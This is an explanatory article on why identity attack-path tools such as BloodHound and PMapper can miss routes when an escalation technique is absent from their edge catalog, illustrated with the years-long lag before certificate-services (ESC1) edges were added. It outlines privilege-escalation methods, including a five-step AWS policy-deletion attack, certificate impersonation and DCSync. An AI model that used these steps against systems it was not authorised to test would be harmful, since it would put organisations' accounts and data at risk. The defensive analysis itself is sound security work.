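# Missed paths in identity attack-path tools: what happens when an escalation technique is not in the edge catalog

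## How attack-path tools turn permissions into a graph

An attack-path tool reads the permissions in an organisation's computer systems, represents them as a graph, and searches the graph for routes by which someone who controls an ordinary account could gain control of a powerful one. Defenders use the tools to find and close these routes, while penetration testers and intruders look for routes they can follow. BloodHound, which the security company SpecterOps maintains, covers Microsoft's Active Directory and Entra ID. Principal Mapper (PMapper) does similar work for Amazon Web Services (AWS).

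Both tools depend on hand-written rules, each of which describes one way a permission or setting gives an attacker control of something. If a route needs a step that no rule covers, the graph does not contain that route and the search cannot find it.

### Principals and their permissions

A principal is an identity that can act in a system, such as a person's user account, a computer, the service account a program runs under, a cloud role, or an AI agent's account. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* defines a principal by its ability to authenticate and hold permissions. Groups do not log in, but administrators usually give permissions to groups, and the members inherit them.

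A directory is the service that stores these identities. Active Directory is Microsoft's directory for Windows networks that an organisation runs itself, and Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory) is Microsoft's cloud directory. Many organisations run both and synchronise accounts between them, so a route can start in one and end in the other.

A tool has to reproduce the access decisions of both Active Directory and Entra ID, which record permissions differently (Robbins, 2025, *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*). In Active Directory, every object carries its own list of who may do what to it, so the list on a user account shows who has full control of that account. Entra ID keeps permissions in roles. A role assignment links a principal, a role and a scope, which is the part of the directory where the assignment applies. If Bob is assigned the Application Administrator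 role across the whole organisation, he can add a new secret to the identity of any application there, even though the application's own record doesn't name him.

AWS policies are documents that allow or deny particular operations on particular resources. An AWS user is a long-term identity, while a role is an identity that a user, a program or an AWS service takes on temporarily. A policy can allow someone to pass a role to a service. For example, someone who starts a virtual machine can attach a role to it, if the role accepts that service, and code on the machine then acts with the role's permissions. A developer who is allowed to start machines and pass an administrator's role to them can therefore gain an administrator's powers, even though no policy gives the developer those powers directly.

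An escalation technique is a known way to use the permissions one holds to gain more permissions or control of another principal. AWS lets users pass roles to several kinds of service, and a rule written for virtual machines does not cover the others.

### Collecting, drawing and searching

The collector is the program that reads permissions and settings from the real system. BloodHound's two main collectors are SharpHound, for Active Directory, and AzureHound, for Entra ID and Microsoft's Azure cloud. SharpHound queries the domain controllers (the servers that run Active Directory) and the Windows machines that belong to the domain.

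The graph leaves out some settings. SharpHound does not collect firewall rules, so BloodHound may show that a user can log in to a machine remotely when a firewall blocks the connection. The developers also left out entries that explicitly deny access. Robbins reports that they did so because they had found such entries extremely rare across hundreds of Active Directory environments. Both omissions can produce false positives, which are reported routes that do not work. A user can discover a false positive by trying the route, but cannot discover a missing route this way.

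Next the tool turns the data into nodes and edges. Nodes stand for users, groups, computers and other objects. An edge type is a rule for deciding when one object can gain control of another or is related to it, and the edge catalog is the full set of edge types in a given version of the tool. An edge in BloodHound is a prediction that a principal acting on an object will succeed. BloodHound makes this prediction without simulating how Windows or Entra ID checks a request.

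Every edge points in the direction of the attack. For group membership, BloodHound draws the arrow from the user to the group, because the user gains whatever the group may do. An arrow from the group to the user would describe the same fact, but it would be useless for finding routes, since a group has no control over its members. The edge for a logged-on user runs from the computer to the user, because an attacker with full control of a computer can impersonate whoever is logged on to it. SpecterOps' *About BloodHound Edges* states that the arrow always shows the direction of attack or privilege. This convention lets edges be chained into paths. At the end of each edge, the attacker has gained something, and the outgoing edges from there are the attacker's next options.

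SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) uses the term access graph for what an ordinary access review examines. An access graph records who may use which resource and treats each permission as an end point, so it doesn't show such chains. An attack graph also shows where control of a resource can lead to control of an identity, as when control of a computer leads to control of its logged-on user's account.

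Some relationships are worth recording even though an attacker cannot use them alone. BloodHound therefore separates traversable edges, which the path search may follow because an attacker who controls the start node can take control of the end node, from non-traversable edges, which the search ignores. For example, Active Directory has two replication permissions that are not enough individually but together let a principal copy password data out of the domain. SpecterOps draws each permission as a non-traversable edge, and BloodHound computes a traversable edge, called DCSync, wherever the two occur together.

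The last stage is searching the graph for attack paths. An attack path is a chain of edges from a starting principal to a target, each of which an attacker could use. BloodHound's pathfinding feature follows only traversable edges. Analysts can also write their own queries. One standard query finds the shortest path from any user to Domain Admins, the group that administers a whole Active Directory domain.

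What an empty result means depends on the query. An analyst who limits a query to three steps will not see a four-step route. If an unlimited search reaches its computing limit, BloodHound returns an error instead of partial results, so an unfinished search should not look like a clean one. An empty result is easier to misread when the query is only for an edge type absent from the database. According to SpecterOps, such a query returns no matches, which is also the result when the database contains the edge type but it connects nothing in the network being examined.

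### The help desk and Bob

SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound* (2024) explains traversable edges using the example of a help-desk group, Service Desk, whose members can reset the password of a user named Bob. Suppose also that Alice belongs to Service Desk and that Bob belongs to Server Admins, a group that administers the company's servers. The collector reads these three facts, and two rules turn them into three edges. The rules below paraphrase the one-line descriptions in SpecterOps' documentation index.

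| What the collector reads | Rule in the edge catalog | Edge in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is a member of Service Desk | MemberOf: members hold every privilege of their group | Alice → Service Desk |
| Service Desk may reset Bob's password | ForceChangePassword: the holder can reset the password without knowing the current one | Service Desk → Bob |
| Bob is a member of Server Admins | MemberOf, as above | Bob → Server Admins |

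The path from Service Desk to Server Admins has two edges, and one more edge connects each help desk member to Service Desk. An intruder who has taken over Alice's account can set a new password for Bob, log in as Bob and administer the servers. A reviewer who looked at the three facts separately would probably approve each of them, because help desks reset passwords and Bob looks after servers.

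If the ForceChangePassword rule is removed from the catalog and nothing else changes, Active Directory still allows the Service Desk group to reset Bob's password. The collector may still read the entry that grants this permission, but no rule turns the entry into an edge. A search from Alice therefore stops at Service Desk, because no edge leads out of the group, and the tool reports no path to Server Admins.

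Suppose instead that the rule stays and an administrator removes the help desk's right over Bob's account. The tool again reports no path, but this time the intruder has lost the route.

### From three edge types to more than a hundred

BloodHound appeared in 2016 and at first supported only Active Directory. Its first model, as co-creator Robbins describes it, had three classes of node (user, computer and group) and three classes of edge. That was enough to find routes that crossed several computers and users, and even the trust boundaries between domains. Robbins attributes much of the tool's early success to this simplicity, because a few well-connected edge types yield many paths.

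SpecterOps has expanded the catalog ever since. In January 2024 it added attack paths through Active Directory Certificate Services, Microsoft's system for issuing digital certificates, along with many non-traversable edges. By 2025 BloodHound also covered Entra ID and Azure, routes between the cloud and local directories, and attacks that relay one machine's login attempt to another.

A count of the edge types that SpecterOps listed in its documentation in March 2026 gives the following:

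| | Traversable | Non-traversable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Directory | 53 | 28 | 81 |
| Entra ID and Azure | 37 | 7 | 44 |
| Total | 90 | 35 | 125 |

By the end of May the documentation index had pages for 130 edge types, including five that are not in the March list. One of the five covers a principal's ability to approve the activation of a privileged role. These counts exclude edge types for other platforms, such as GitHub, which BloodHound users can load as extensions. In July 2026 SpecterOps (2026) added edges for a technique in which an attacker who can change a certain attribute of an account links a certificate to the account and logs in as its owner. The new edges also require a new version of SharpHound, so an organisation that updates BloodHound but keeps its old collector does not get them.

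The number of edge types is a poor measure of coverage. BloodHound splits some techniques across several edge types. The March list, for example, has four for relayed logins, one for each kind of service that receives the login. Other edge types combine many techniques, such as GenericAll, which covers anything an attacker can do with full control of an object. The count also can't show what share of all techniques the tool covers, because nobody can list the ones that haven't been found yet. Still, the catalog has grown from three edge types to 90 traversable ones, so a clean result in 2016 covered far fewer kinds of step than it would today. Some of the permissions behind the later edge types had already been part of Active Directory for years.

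PMapper applies the same approach to AWS. Erik Steringer wrote it at the security consultancy NCC Group, and other developers have since maintained a separate version. According to ramimac.me's *An AWS IAM Security Tooling Reference [2024]* (2024), PMapper builds a graph of the users and roles in an AWS account and traverses it to find who can escalate privileges and which principals can access other principals. Later versions account for more of the AWS policy layers that can affect a request, including limits that an organisation sets above the account level, and show which AWS services can access which roles. These improvements help PMapper judge whether AWS would permit a step, but they don't add rules for kinds of steps it doesn't already cover.

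### Missed paths

A no-path result is a tool's report that it found no attack path from a given start to a given target. It is a false negative if a usable path exists in the real system. The discussion below focuses on unmodeled edge types. An unmodeled edge type is an escalation technique that works in the real system but has no edge type in the tool's catalog. In the altered help-desk example, ForceChangePassword is an unmodeled edge type and the report about Alice is a false negative.

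A false negative can also occur because the collector failed to reach some machines or the analyst limited the search too tightly. A user can check for both. BloodHound can report what percentage of local administrators and login sessions it collected, but that percentage could be 100 even if the ForceChangePassword rule were missing, because it measures only how much of the expected data arrived.

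In its 2025 report, SpecterOps presents it as a strength that each edge represents a technique drawn from real attacks, and describes the edges as "known opportunities for adversary progression". This is a good reason to take a reported path seriously, since attackers have used steps of that kind before. An empty result is much less reassuring, because an attacker may use a technique that is not yet in the catalog. If the tool finds no path for Alice, the help desk's managers cannot tell from that result whether the route to the servers is closed or the tool lacks a rule for it.

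## What a "no path" result proves

A no-path result for Alice describes the graph the tool built. It applies to the company's real network only if the graph contains every step an attacker could take there.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

Let D be the collected data and R the edge catalog. Applying the rules in R to the facts in D produces a set of edges. Reach(s; R, D) is the set of objects, other than s, that an attacker starting at s can reach by following those edges. The tool computes this set by taking every object one edge away from s, then every object one edge further on, and so on until a round adds nothing new. A no-path result for a target t means t is not in Reach(s; R, D).

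Now suppose the tool's developers add some rules, which gives a larger catalog R′. Suppose also that rules only ever draw edges, so no rule can erase an edge that another rule drew. Every edge of the old graph is then in the new one, so every old path survives too, and the set of reachable objects can grow but cannot shrink:

If R ⊆ R′, then Reach(s; R, D) ⊆ Reach(s; R′, D).

This property is called monotonicity. It also holds when D grows, as long as each rule tests only whether certain facts are present, because a new fact cannot undo conditions that older facts already met.

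Let T(s) be the reachable authority of s in the real system, meaning everything s could come to control. Two conditions relate T(s) to the tool's answer.

- If an attacker could really use every edge in the graph, then everything in Reach(s; R, D) is also in T(s). The tool's set is a lower bound on true reach, or an under-approximation.
- If R has a rule for every kind of step that works and D has every fact those rules need, then everything in T(s) is also in Reach(s; R, D). The tool's set is an upper bound, or an over-approximation.

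A reported path is correct if all its edges work, but a no-path result is only proof if the catalog includes every technique an attacker could use. A tool whose edges all work can be right about every path it reports and still miss most of the paths that exist. An incomplete catalog may still give the right answer if the missing technique applies to nobody in the network, but nobody could tell this from the result.

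Real tools can fail both conditions. A security tester who writes as simondotsh ran into trouble with BloodHound's Contains edge, which connects a directory container to the objects inside it. In version 4.2, the edge represented both permissions that pass down from a container to its contents and group policies, which are settings that administrators apply to a whole part of the directory. One path ran from a group with full control of a container to Domain Admins, which sat inside the container. The path was false because Active Directory by default stops Domain Admins from inheriting permissions. Without a close look at the data, the tester would have reported about twice as many users with a route to domain administration as actually had one.

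Deleting the false edges was meant to bring the graph closer to a lower bound, but it also removed real paths and so moved the graph further from an upper bound. An attacker who controls a group policy can still use it against members of Domain Admins, so the tester had to add a new edge type to restore those paths.

### The closed-world assumption

Reading "no path found" as "no path exists" treats whatever the tool could not derive as false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the closed-world assumption. His example is an airline's database of flights and the cities they connect. A user who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not connect them, although the database does not state this. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so people record the positive ones and infer the negative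 ones.

Formally, under the closed-world assumption, one adds the negation of every simple fact that the database does not imply, then answers questions from the enlarged database. Under the open-world assumption, a fact that one can neither derive nor refute is unknown. Reiter compares the two with a small table of teachers and students, in which two of the four teachers are listed as teaching student B. Asked who does not teach B, a closed-world reader names the other two teachers, while an open-world reader names nobody because the table does not rule out further lessons.

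Reiter writes that leaving out negative facts "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". An airline can have that knowledge about its flights because it decides which ones exist. Escalation techniques, however, follow from how Windows or AWS behaves, and researchers find them one at a time. Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper, calls the closed and open readings equally reasonable ways to interpret a database. An administrator with a good collector might defend the closed reading for the facts in D, but only the open reading is defensible for the rules in R. Under the open reading, a no-path result doesn't establish whether a path exists.

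One of Reiter's theorems explains why the mistake is hard to notice. A closed-world reading can contradict the database. For example, if a database records only that Bob is in Boston or Vancouver, neither location is derivable, so the closed-world reading makes both false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which include plain facts and rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". Edge rules that test only for the presence of facts have this form, so a no-path result from them never conflicts with anything in R or D. Checking the tool's contents against each other therefore will not reveal a missing rule.

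### One added rule

An invented network with six objects shows how much a single rule can matter. The objects are an AI agent's account A, a group G, a user U, a container O, a domain M and a server S. The collector reads these facts:

- A is a member of G.
- G may reset U's password.
- U holds a permission p on O.
- O and S belong to M.

The catalog has a rule for membership, a rule for password resets, and a rule that control of a domain gives control of the objects in it. The search from A finds G, then U, and stops. The collector read U's permission p on O, but no rule turns p into an edge. The domain has edges to O and S, but no edge connects U to the domain.

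Suppose a researcher now discovers that anyone who holds p on a container can take control of the whole domain, and the developers add that rule. The tool draws one new edge, from U to M.

| | Before the new rule | After the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | A → G, G → U, M → O, M → S | the same four, and U → M |
| Objects A can reach | G, U | G, U, M, O, S |
| Pairs of objects with a path from one to the other | 5 | 14 |

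D is the same in both columns, and in the real system the agent's account could have taken over the server all along. An administrator who ran the tool before and after the update would see the agent's reach jump from two objects to five, and might look for a permissions change that never happened.

The new edge adds nine pairs because three objects (A, G and U) can reach its start and three (M, O and S) lie at or beyond its end. If p had given control only of a printer that controls nothing else, the new rule would have added three pairs. One missing rule in the middle of the graph can therefore hide many routes, depending on the network. Robbins makes the same point when he advises people who extend BloodHound to watch for the longer patterns that emerge when edges connect. He observes that many contributors propose edges that link objects only one to one.

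### Five causes of missed paths

An unmodeled edge type is one of five reasons a tool may miss a working path. The other four can occur even when the catalog has a rule for every step.

| Cause | What goes wrong | How a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodeled edge type | R has no rule for a step that works | Only by learning of the technique from another source |
| Data not collected | D lacks a fact that a rule needs | Review which systems and settings the collector covered |
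| Policy condition misjudged | The tool wrongly concludes that a condition blocks the step | Test the request in the real system or a policy simulator |
| Known relationship left out of the search | The graph contains the relationship, but the path search does not follow it | Query for non-traversable edges |
| Limit on search length | The path has more steps than the search allows | Search again with a higher limit |

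Gaps in the data can come from the choice of collector. According to CISO2CISO's slide deck *BloodHound Unleashed* (2023), the alternative collector RustHound did not gather login sessions. Without sessions, BloodHound cannot draw edges from computers to their logged-on users, even though the catalog has the rule. Data can also be lost after collection. simondotsh found that BloodHound's collector had recorded which objects block inherited permissions, but the import step discarded this. D, in the notation used here, contains only the data that reaches the graph.

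A policy condition can look effective when it is not. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, found an AWS policy that someone had apparently copied from one account to another without changing the account identifiers. Both accounts had a role with the same name, so a statement that denied certain actions to the role in the first account had no effect on the role in the second. A tool that compared only the role names would wrongly report those actions as blocked and miss the attacks that Shevrin and Margalit found.

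Relationships that a tool records but does not follow are harder to judge. simondotsh describes a principal who holds one of the two replication permissions that SpecterOps combines into the DCSync edge, and who can also edit a group that holds the other. The principal can join the group and get both. If the tool computes the DCSync edge only from permissions that principals hold at collection time, a search along traversable edges will miss this path. SpecterOps also has a non-traversable edge for people who can edit scripts in Jamf, a system for managing Apple devices. According to SpecterOps' *jamf_ScriptsNonTraversable*, editing a script does not run it, and someone must also configure a policy that does. Leaving this edge out of the search is correct unless both conditions are met in a way that no other edge covers.

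The limit on search length is the simplest cause. A search of at most k steps returns a subset of Reach(s; R, D), and raising k enlarges the subset until it equals the full set.

### A model checker for AWS

More thorough search methods can deal with several of these causes. Shevrin and Margalit tried one, model checking, on Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS service that controls who can do what. Model checking explores the states that a formal model can enter and looks for one that violates a stated property. Here the property is that the attacker never achieves a chosen goal, such as reading a particular file.

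Each state of the model is a long list of true-or-false variables. Some describe the organisation, such as which policies apply to a role and who may take it on. Others describe the attacker's current request and the principals whose credentials the attacker holds. For each policy, Shevrin and Margalit recorded only whether it is original, rewritten or deleted, rather than every text an attacker might write into it. They assumed that an attacker who rewrites a policy makes it as permissive as possible. For each name, they recorded only which of the patterns in the policies it matches.

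A formula based on AWS's published flowchart determines whether a request succeeds in a given state. A second set of formulas, the action semantics, determines how each action changes the state. For example, when an attacker rewrites a role's own policy, the model marks that policy as "rewritten" and leaves the other roles' policies unchanged. When the attacker assumes a role, the model adds it to the attacker's credentials. Shevrin and Margalit wrote semantics for about sixty actions, chosen because they change policies or appear in known escalation techniques. These semantics serve as the edge catalog, so any other AWS action can be a target in the model but cannot help an attacker reach one.

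The checker writes a formula that describes a one-step attack and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds some, those values describe an attack, known in model checking as a trace. If not, the checker tries two steps, then three, up to a limit.

Shevrin and Margalit illustrate this with an administrator role in one department and a storage area named "classified" that belongs to another. The administrator role may create and change roles whose names start with its own department's prefix, but it may not change itself. The storage area's policy lets only the other department's roles read its files, and denies everyone else. An attacker who holds the administrator role can still read the files, in five steps:

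1. The attacker creates a role with the permitted prefix.
2. The attacker gives the new role wide permissions over storage.
3. The attacker takes on the new role.
4. Acting as that role, the attacker deletes the storage area's policy, including its deny statement.
5. The attacker reads a file.

A scan of each policy for dangerous permissions could miss this attack, because the attack depends on how several permissions and naming patterns combine. It also depends on a role that did not exist when the data was collected. The model has a fixed number of spare places for objects created after collection.

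Shevrin and Margalit planted attacks in data from a large financial institution and timed how long the checker, running on a laptop, took to find them. They compared their true-or-false model with a version that handled names as ordinary text, and stopped any run after 1,200 seconds.

| Data searched | Steps in the planted attack | True-or-false model | Version with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, 200–300 resources | 1 | 3.8 s | 4.7 s |
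| One account, 200–300 resources | 5 | 16.8 s | timed out |
| One account, 600–700 resources | 1 | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| One account, 600–700 resources | 5 | 37.9 s | timed out |
| 5 accounts | 2 | 26.3 s | 149.1 s |
| 20 accounts | 2 | 84.5 s | timed out |
| 80 accounts | 2 | 389.4 s | timed out |

These times are practical for a security team, although the times for 10 or 20 accounts are longer than the abstract's claim of under a minute for "tens of AWS accounts". The table only covers cases where an attack exists. It doesn't show how long a negative answer takes, which requires the checker to search every depth up to its limit.

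In principle, a model checker can prove that a target is safe at any depth. One method, k-induction, tries to prove that if the last k steps were safe, the next must be safe too. If it succeeds, the search can stop, and the result covers attacks of every length. Shevrin and Margalit left such proofs out to concentrate on finding attacks. When a security team at the institution used the checker on pre-production data, 99 of its 141 requests returned attacks and 42 returned nothing up to a depth of 10. Shevrin and Margalit report that the target was in fact unreachable in all 42 cases, but they also write that such a result is not a proof and that someone should examine each case further.

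A completed proof would still apply only to the modelled actions. Some techniques may be missing from the model or not yet discovered. Shevrin and Margalit write that the checker "will not be able to produce traces with these exploits". They describe the model as neither complete nor sound, so it can miss real attacks and report false ones. They expect developers to reduce the gaps by adding techniques as researchers publish them, which is also how BloodHound's catalog grows.

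In *TAC*, Hu, Wang, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) derived their own rules from AWS documentation. They rated Shevrin and Margalit's earlier model as missing a whole category of escalation, in which one AWS service changes another's permissions on the attacker's behalf. Their example is updating a CloudFormation stack, a group of AWS resources that AWS manages together, to give a program in the stack a more powerful role. Shevrin and Margalit did include stack updates, but the only effect they modeled was the attacker gaining the stack's own role. So a catalog can include an action but miss one of its effects, and a list of covered actions would not show the gap.

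### Deny rules

The monotonicity argument holds only if facts and rules can only add reach. In AWS, a request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and no statement denies it. If a collector reads the allow statement but misses the deny statement, the tool draws an edge that does not work. Collecting the missing statement removes the edge, so more data can make Reach(s; R, D) smaller. Improving how the tool handles deny statements can have the same effect. Reiter's guarantee of consistency also no longer applies, because a rule with the condition "and nothing denies it" is not a Horn clause.

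Deny rules also matter during an attack. Shevrin and Margalit take a stricter definition of monotonicity from Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik's *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, under which no action an attacker takes interferes with the attacker's ability to take any other. AWS does not satisfy this definition, because an attacker might attach a policy that allows one action and denies another, giving up a permission now to gain more later. A search that only accumulates permissions could report a path in which an earlier step blocks a later one.

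A graph can also miss a real attack. In the five-step example, the original data contains a statement that denies the administrator's department access to the files. A graph drawn from that data has no direct edge from the department's roles to the files, so it misses the attack unless some rule covers deleting the policy. Developers can fix this by adding an edge type that treats anyone who is allowed to delete a storage area's policy and then grant themselves access as controlling its files. Because this edge includes removing the deny statement in a single step, the search can keep adding objects without tracking what has changed. The fix covers only the combinations that developers thought to encode.

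Designers can also choose which kind of error to favor. Shevrin and Margalit's model does not cover network addresses, so it cannot evaluate a condition that depends on where a request comes from. They assume that the attacker meets any such condition on a permission, and that a denial with such a condition does not apply. Both assumptions expand the attacker's reach in the model, which avoids some false negatives but adds false positives. BloodHound's omission of deny entries has the same effect. Neither choice helps when the catalog lacks the escalation step itself.

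Analysts accept monotonicity for speed. Research on attacks that spread from machine to machine has faced the same trade-off. According to *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis*, model checkers scale badly, while methods that assume monotonicity cannot represent some real situations. The assumption can also mislead experts. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) argued that analysts could ignore deletions in one simple class of systems, because commands there test only for the presence of rights. Tripunitara and Li showed in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this argument was wrong. Under the 1976 definition, a right leaks when a command puts it where it was absent immediately before, so deleting a right and then restoring it can count as a leak. The theorem was still true, and they supplied a corrected proof.

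### Undecidability

Harrison and colleagues are better known for a separate limit. They represented a computer system as a table of who holds which rights over which objects, with a finite set of commands that change the table, and proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a given right could ever leak. This is because the commands can imitate any computer program, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will reach a given state. Tripunitara and Li extended the result to other definitions of safety. An algorithm can answer the question for some more restricted systems. One exists for systems without commands that create new users or objects, though it probably takes exponential time. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes another system, from 1976, in which the time grows only in proportion to the system's size. Searching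 a finite attack graph with a fixed catalog is also decidable, but the answer is guaranteed to be correct only for the rules in the model, which may be incomplete. In the six-object network, the search with three rules finishes almost immediately and gives the wrong answer about the server.

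## How a published technique becomes an edge: certificate services in BloodHound

BloodHound had a gap like the one in that network for more than two and a half years. In June 2021, two researchers described how ordinary users could take over a Windows domain through Active Directory Certificate Services (AD CS), Microsoft's certificate system. SpecterOps, which maintains BloodHound, published their work on its own blog, so it knew about the techniques from the first day. It released the first edges for them in January 2024.

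### Certificates as logins

A certificate is a signed electronic document that ties an identity to a pair of cryptographic keys. Someone who holds the private key can use the certificate to prove that identity. A server called a certificate authority (CA) issues and signs certificates. Organisations use AD CS certificates to encrypt files, sign documents and log people in, for example with smart cards.

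Certificate templates are directory objects that determine who may request a certificate, what it can be used for and how long it lasts. To get a certificate, a client creates a key pair and sends the certificate authority (CA) a request that names a template. The CA checks that the requester may use that template, fills in the certificate according to the template's settings and signs it.

When someone logs in with a certificate, the domain controller checks that it trusts the issuing CA and then works out which account the certificate belongs to. By default, it looks for an account name in a field called the subject alternative name. If the certificate is valid for logins, whoever sets this field chooses which account the certificate can log in to. The certificate keeps working even after the account's owner changes the password.

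*Certified Pre-Owned* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2021) describes eight escalation techniques, numbered ESC1 to ESC8. In ESC1, a certificate template lets the requester specify the subject alternative name, so an ordinary employee with access to the template can obtain a certificate in a domain administrator's name and log in as that administrator. Schroeder and Christensen report that nearly every AD CS environment they examined for these misconfigurations was vulnerable.

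### From publication to the first edge

One of the eight techniques was already public. In 2016 the certificate-management company Keyfactor warned about a CA setting that lets requesters specify the subject alternative name with any template. SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 3* (2024) identifies this setting as the basis of ESC6. The 2016 warning did not cover ESC1, which depends on a setting in an individual template.

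*Certified Pre-Owned* appeared on 17 June 2021 with a toolkit that administrators could use to audit their certificate settings. Schroeder and Christensen held back two attack tools for about 45 days because they considered the problems severe and widespread. With the audit toolkit, defenders could look for ESC1 from the start, but only outside BloodHound. A list of misconfigured templates shows which accounts can abuse each one directly, but not who could first take over one of those accounts.

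The security researcher Oliver Lyak filled some of the gap. In *Active Directory Certificate Services enumeration and abuse*, he describes version 2.0 of his tool Certipy, which found templates and CAs and saved them in a file for the standard BloodHound, with separate queries for analysing them. By August 2022, Certipy 4.0 produced data for a modified copy of BloodHound that Lyak had built to support certificate services. People who knew about this copy could work with certificate data in a graph about 17 months before SpecterOps offered its own version. SpecterOps later thanked Lyak and called his work an inspiration.

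Meanwhile the techniques kept changing. In 2022 Lyak found a flaw in how domain controllers match certificates to accounts, and Microsoft changed the matching in response. Lyak then described two situations, which he named ESC9 and ESC10, where a similar attack still worked. SpecterOps' *Certificates and Pwnage and Patches Oh My* (2022) recounts these events. Microsoft's change also narrowed the conditions under which ESC6 works, so a developer who had encoded ESC6 in 2021 would have had to revise the rule.

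The length of the lag depends slightly on which event one counts as the end:

| Date | Event | Days after *Certified Pre-Owned* |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2024 | SpecterOps announces certificate attack paths for the paid edition | 936 |
| 24 January 2024 | SpecterOps explains the ESC1 edge and offers certificate support as an early-access feature | 951 |
| 14 February 2024 | Certificate support becomes generally available | 972 |

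The first date comes from the press release *SpecterOps adds protection for Active Directory Certificate Services to BloodHound Enterprise* in SecurityInfoWatch (2024), the second from SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 1* (2024), and the third from SpecterOps' *BloodHound v5.6.0 Release Notes* (2024).

On 4 March SpecterOps (2024) released more edges, covering variants of ESC6, ESC9 and ESC10, and on 9 May SpecterOps (2024) added ESC13. The company's explanatory posts are a poor guide to release dates, since its post about ESC6, ESC9 and ESC10 came out on 11 September, six months after the edges. The ESC6 release came more than seven years after Keyfactor's warning.

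The May release also fixed the ESC1 edge, which BloodHound had not always drawn correctly across multiple domains. Some organisations may therefore have missed an ESC1 path even though their version of BloodHound included the edge.

These dates show how long the gap lasted, but not how many no-path results were wrong because of it. Schroeder and Christensen's "nearly every environment" suggests that many were, but they give no count, and they looked at environments that a security firm had reason to examine. Their finding also combines all the escalations they looked for, so it doesn't give a rate for ESC1 alone. BloodHound may have reported some other path to domain administration in many of those networks, in which case its users at least knew they had a problem. Rerunning old BloodHound data through the new version wouldn't show how many results were wrong, because the old data doesn't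 include certificate templates.

### The nine conditions of ESC1

SpecterOps attributes the delay to the complexity of AD CS, which made it hard to design edges that were simple to use. For example, Schroeder and Christensen's post lists six conditions for ESC1. SpecterOps added three more. Two concern whether domain controllers trust the CA, and the third, which people take for granted, is that the CA offers the template.

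| | Condition | How BloodHound represents it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The principal may request certificates from the template | Edge from the principal to the template |
| 2 | The requester may write the subject alternative name | Property of the template |
| 3 | The certificate is valid for logging in | Property of the template |
| 4 | No manager has to approve the request | Property of the template |
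| 5 | No holder of a special certificate has to co-sign the request | Property of the template |
| 6 | The principal may request certificates from the CA | Edge from the principal to the CA |
| 7 | Domain controllers accept this CA's certificates for logins | Edges from the CA to a store of trusted certificates, and from the store to the domain |
| 8 | Domain controllers trust the CAs that vouch for this one | Edges up the chain of CAs and on to the domain |
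| 9 | The CA offers the template | Edge from the template to the CA |

None of these conditions by itself gives anyone control of another account. Employees need the right to request certificates to get certificates in their own names. A template that lets the requester choose the name is useful for web servers, and is harmless if its certificates cannot be used to log in. Automatic approval saves managers work. Conditions 7 and 8 describe a normally functioning CA.

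All nine conditions must also hold for the same template and the same CA. For example, one template might let requesters choose any name but produce certificates only for encryption, while another produces login certificates but takes the name from the requester's account. Together they meet every condition in the table, but neither is vulnerable to ESC1.

An ordinary path search cannot express this. At each object the search may follow any outgoing edge, so it can find a chain of steps, but it can't require several facts to be true together. SpecterOps handles the problem with a derived edge, which is a traversable edge that the tool computes from several conditions that must all hold. The DCSync edge is the smallest example. If p is a principal and d a domain:

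GetChanges(p, d) and GetChangesAll(p, d) → DCSync(p, d)

GetChanges and GetChangesAll are the two replication permissions behind DCSync. The ESC1 rule has the same form with more conditions. BloodHound draws an edge called ADCSESC1 from p to d if there is some template t and some CA c such that:

- p and t meet conditions 1 to 5,
- p and c meet condition 6,
- c and d meet conditions 7 and 8,
- t and c meet condition 9.

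The edge can start at a user, group or computer. SpecterOps' *ADCSESC1* explains that this principal can impersonate any user or computer in the forest, a group of domains that share a common configuration. The edge therefore ends at the forest's root domain.

One ADCSESC1 edge can represent several ways to carry out the attack. In SpecterOps' example, a user can choose from four templates and two CAs, so fixing only one template would leave the edge in place. BloodHound therefore lets users open a derived edge and see all the objects and relationships behind it. When only one template and one CA are involved, breaking any of the nine conditions blocks the attack, so the administrator can choose the least disruptive change.

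Before SpecterOps could write this rule, it had to add five object types to the graph: one for templates, one for the store of trusted certificates and three for different kinds of CA record. It also added seven types of non-traversable edge to connect them. Of the new edges, the path search could follow only ADCSESC1.

SharpHound, the collector, also had to change. Active Directory divides its contents into partitions, and SharpHound had traditionally read only the default one, which holds users, groups and computers. AD CS keeps its objects in the Configuration partition, which every writable domain controller in the forest stores. SharpHound could read this data from a single domain controller, using the same protocol as before and without special access, but there was little reason to collect it until BloodHound had rules for certificates. In the notation used earlier, both R and D were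 incomplete, so a new rule without the new data would have found nothing.

Some conditions were harder to evaluate than they look. Two attributes of a template describe what its certificates can be used for, and they can conflict. SpecterOps ran tests and found that which one takes effect depends on the template's version. The permissions in condition 6 also exist in two places. The CA uses the copy on its own server and ignores changes to the copy in the directory. SharpHound tries to read both and uses the server's copy if it can. If it can read only the directory's copy, BloodHound may show an edge that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

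One advantage of waiting was that mistakes in the published research could be corrected first. Schroeder and Christensen had been unclear about what certificates could do in ESC2, a technique that involves templates with unrestricted uses. They corrected their account five days after publication, once other people had written to explain. A developer who had encoded ESC2 in the first week might have added an edge to the domain that did not work. The risk of such errors can justify a delay of weeks or months for a disputed technique, but it does little to explain the 951-day delay for ESC1, whose main conditions Schroeder and Christensen had set out in June 2021.

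### Certificate techniques without an edge

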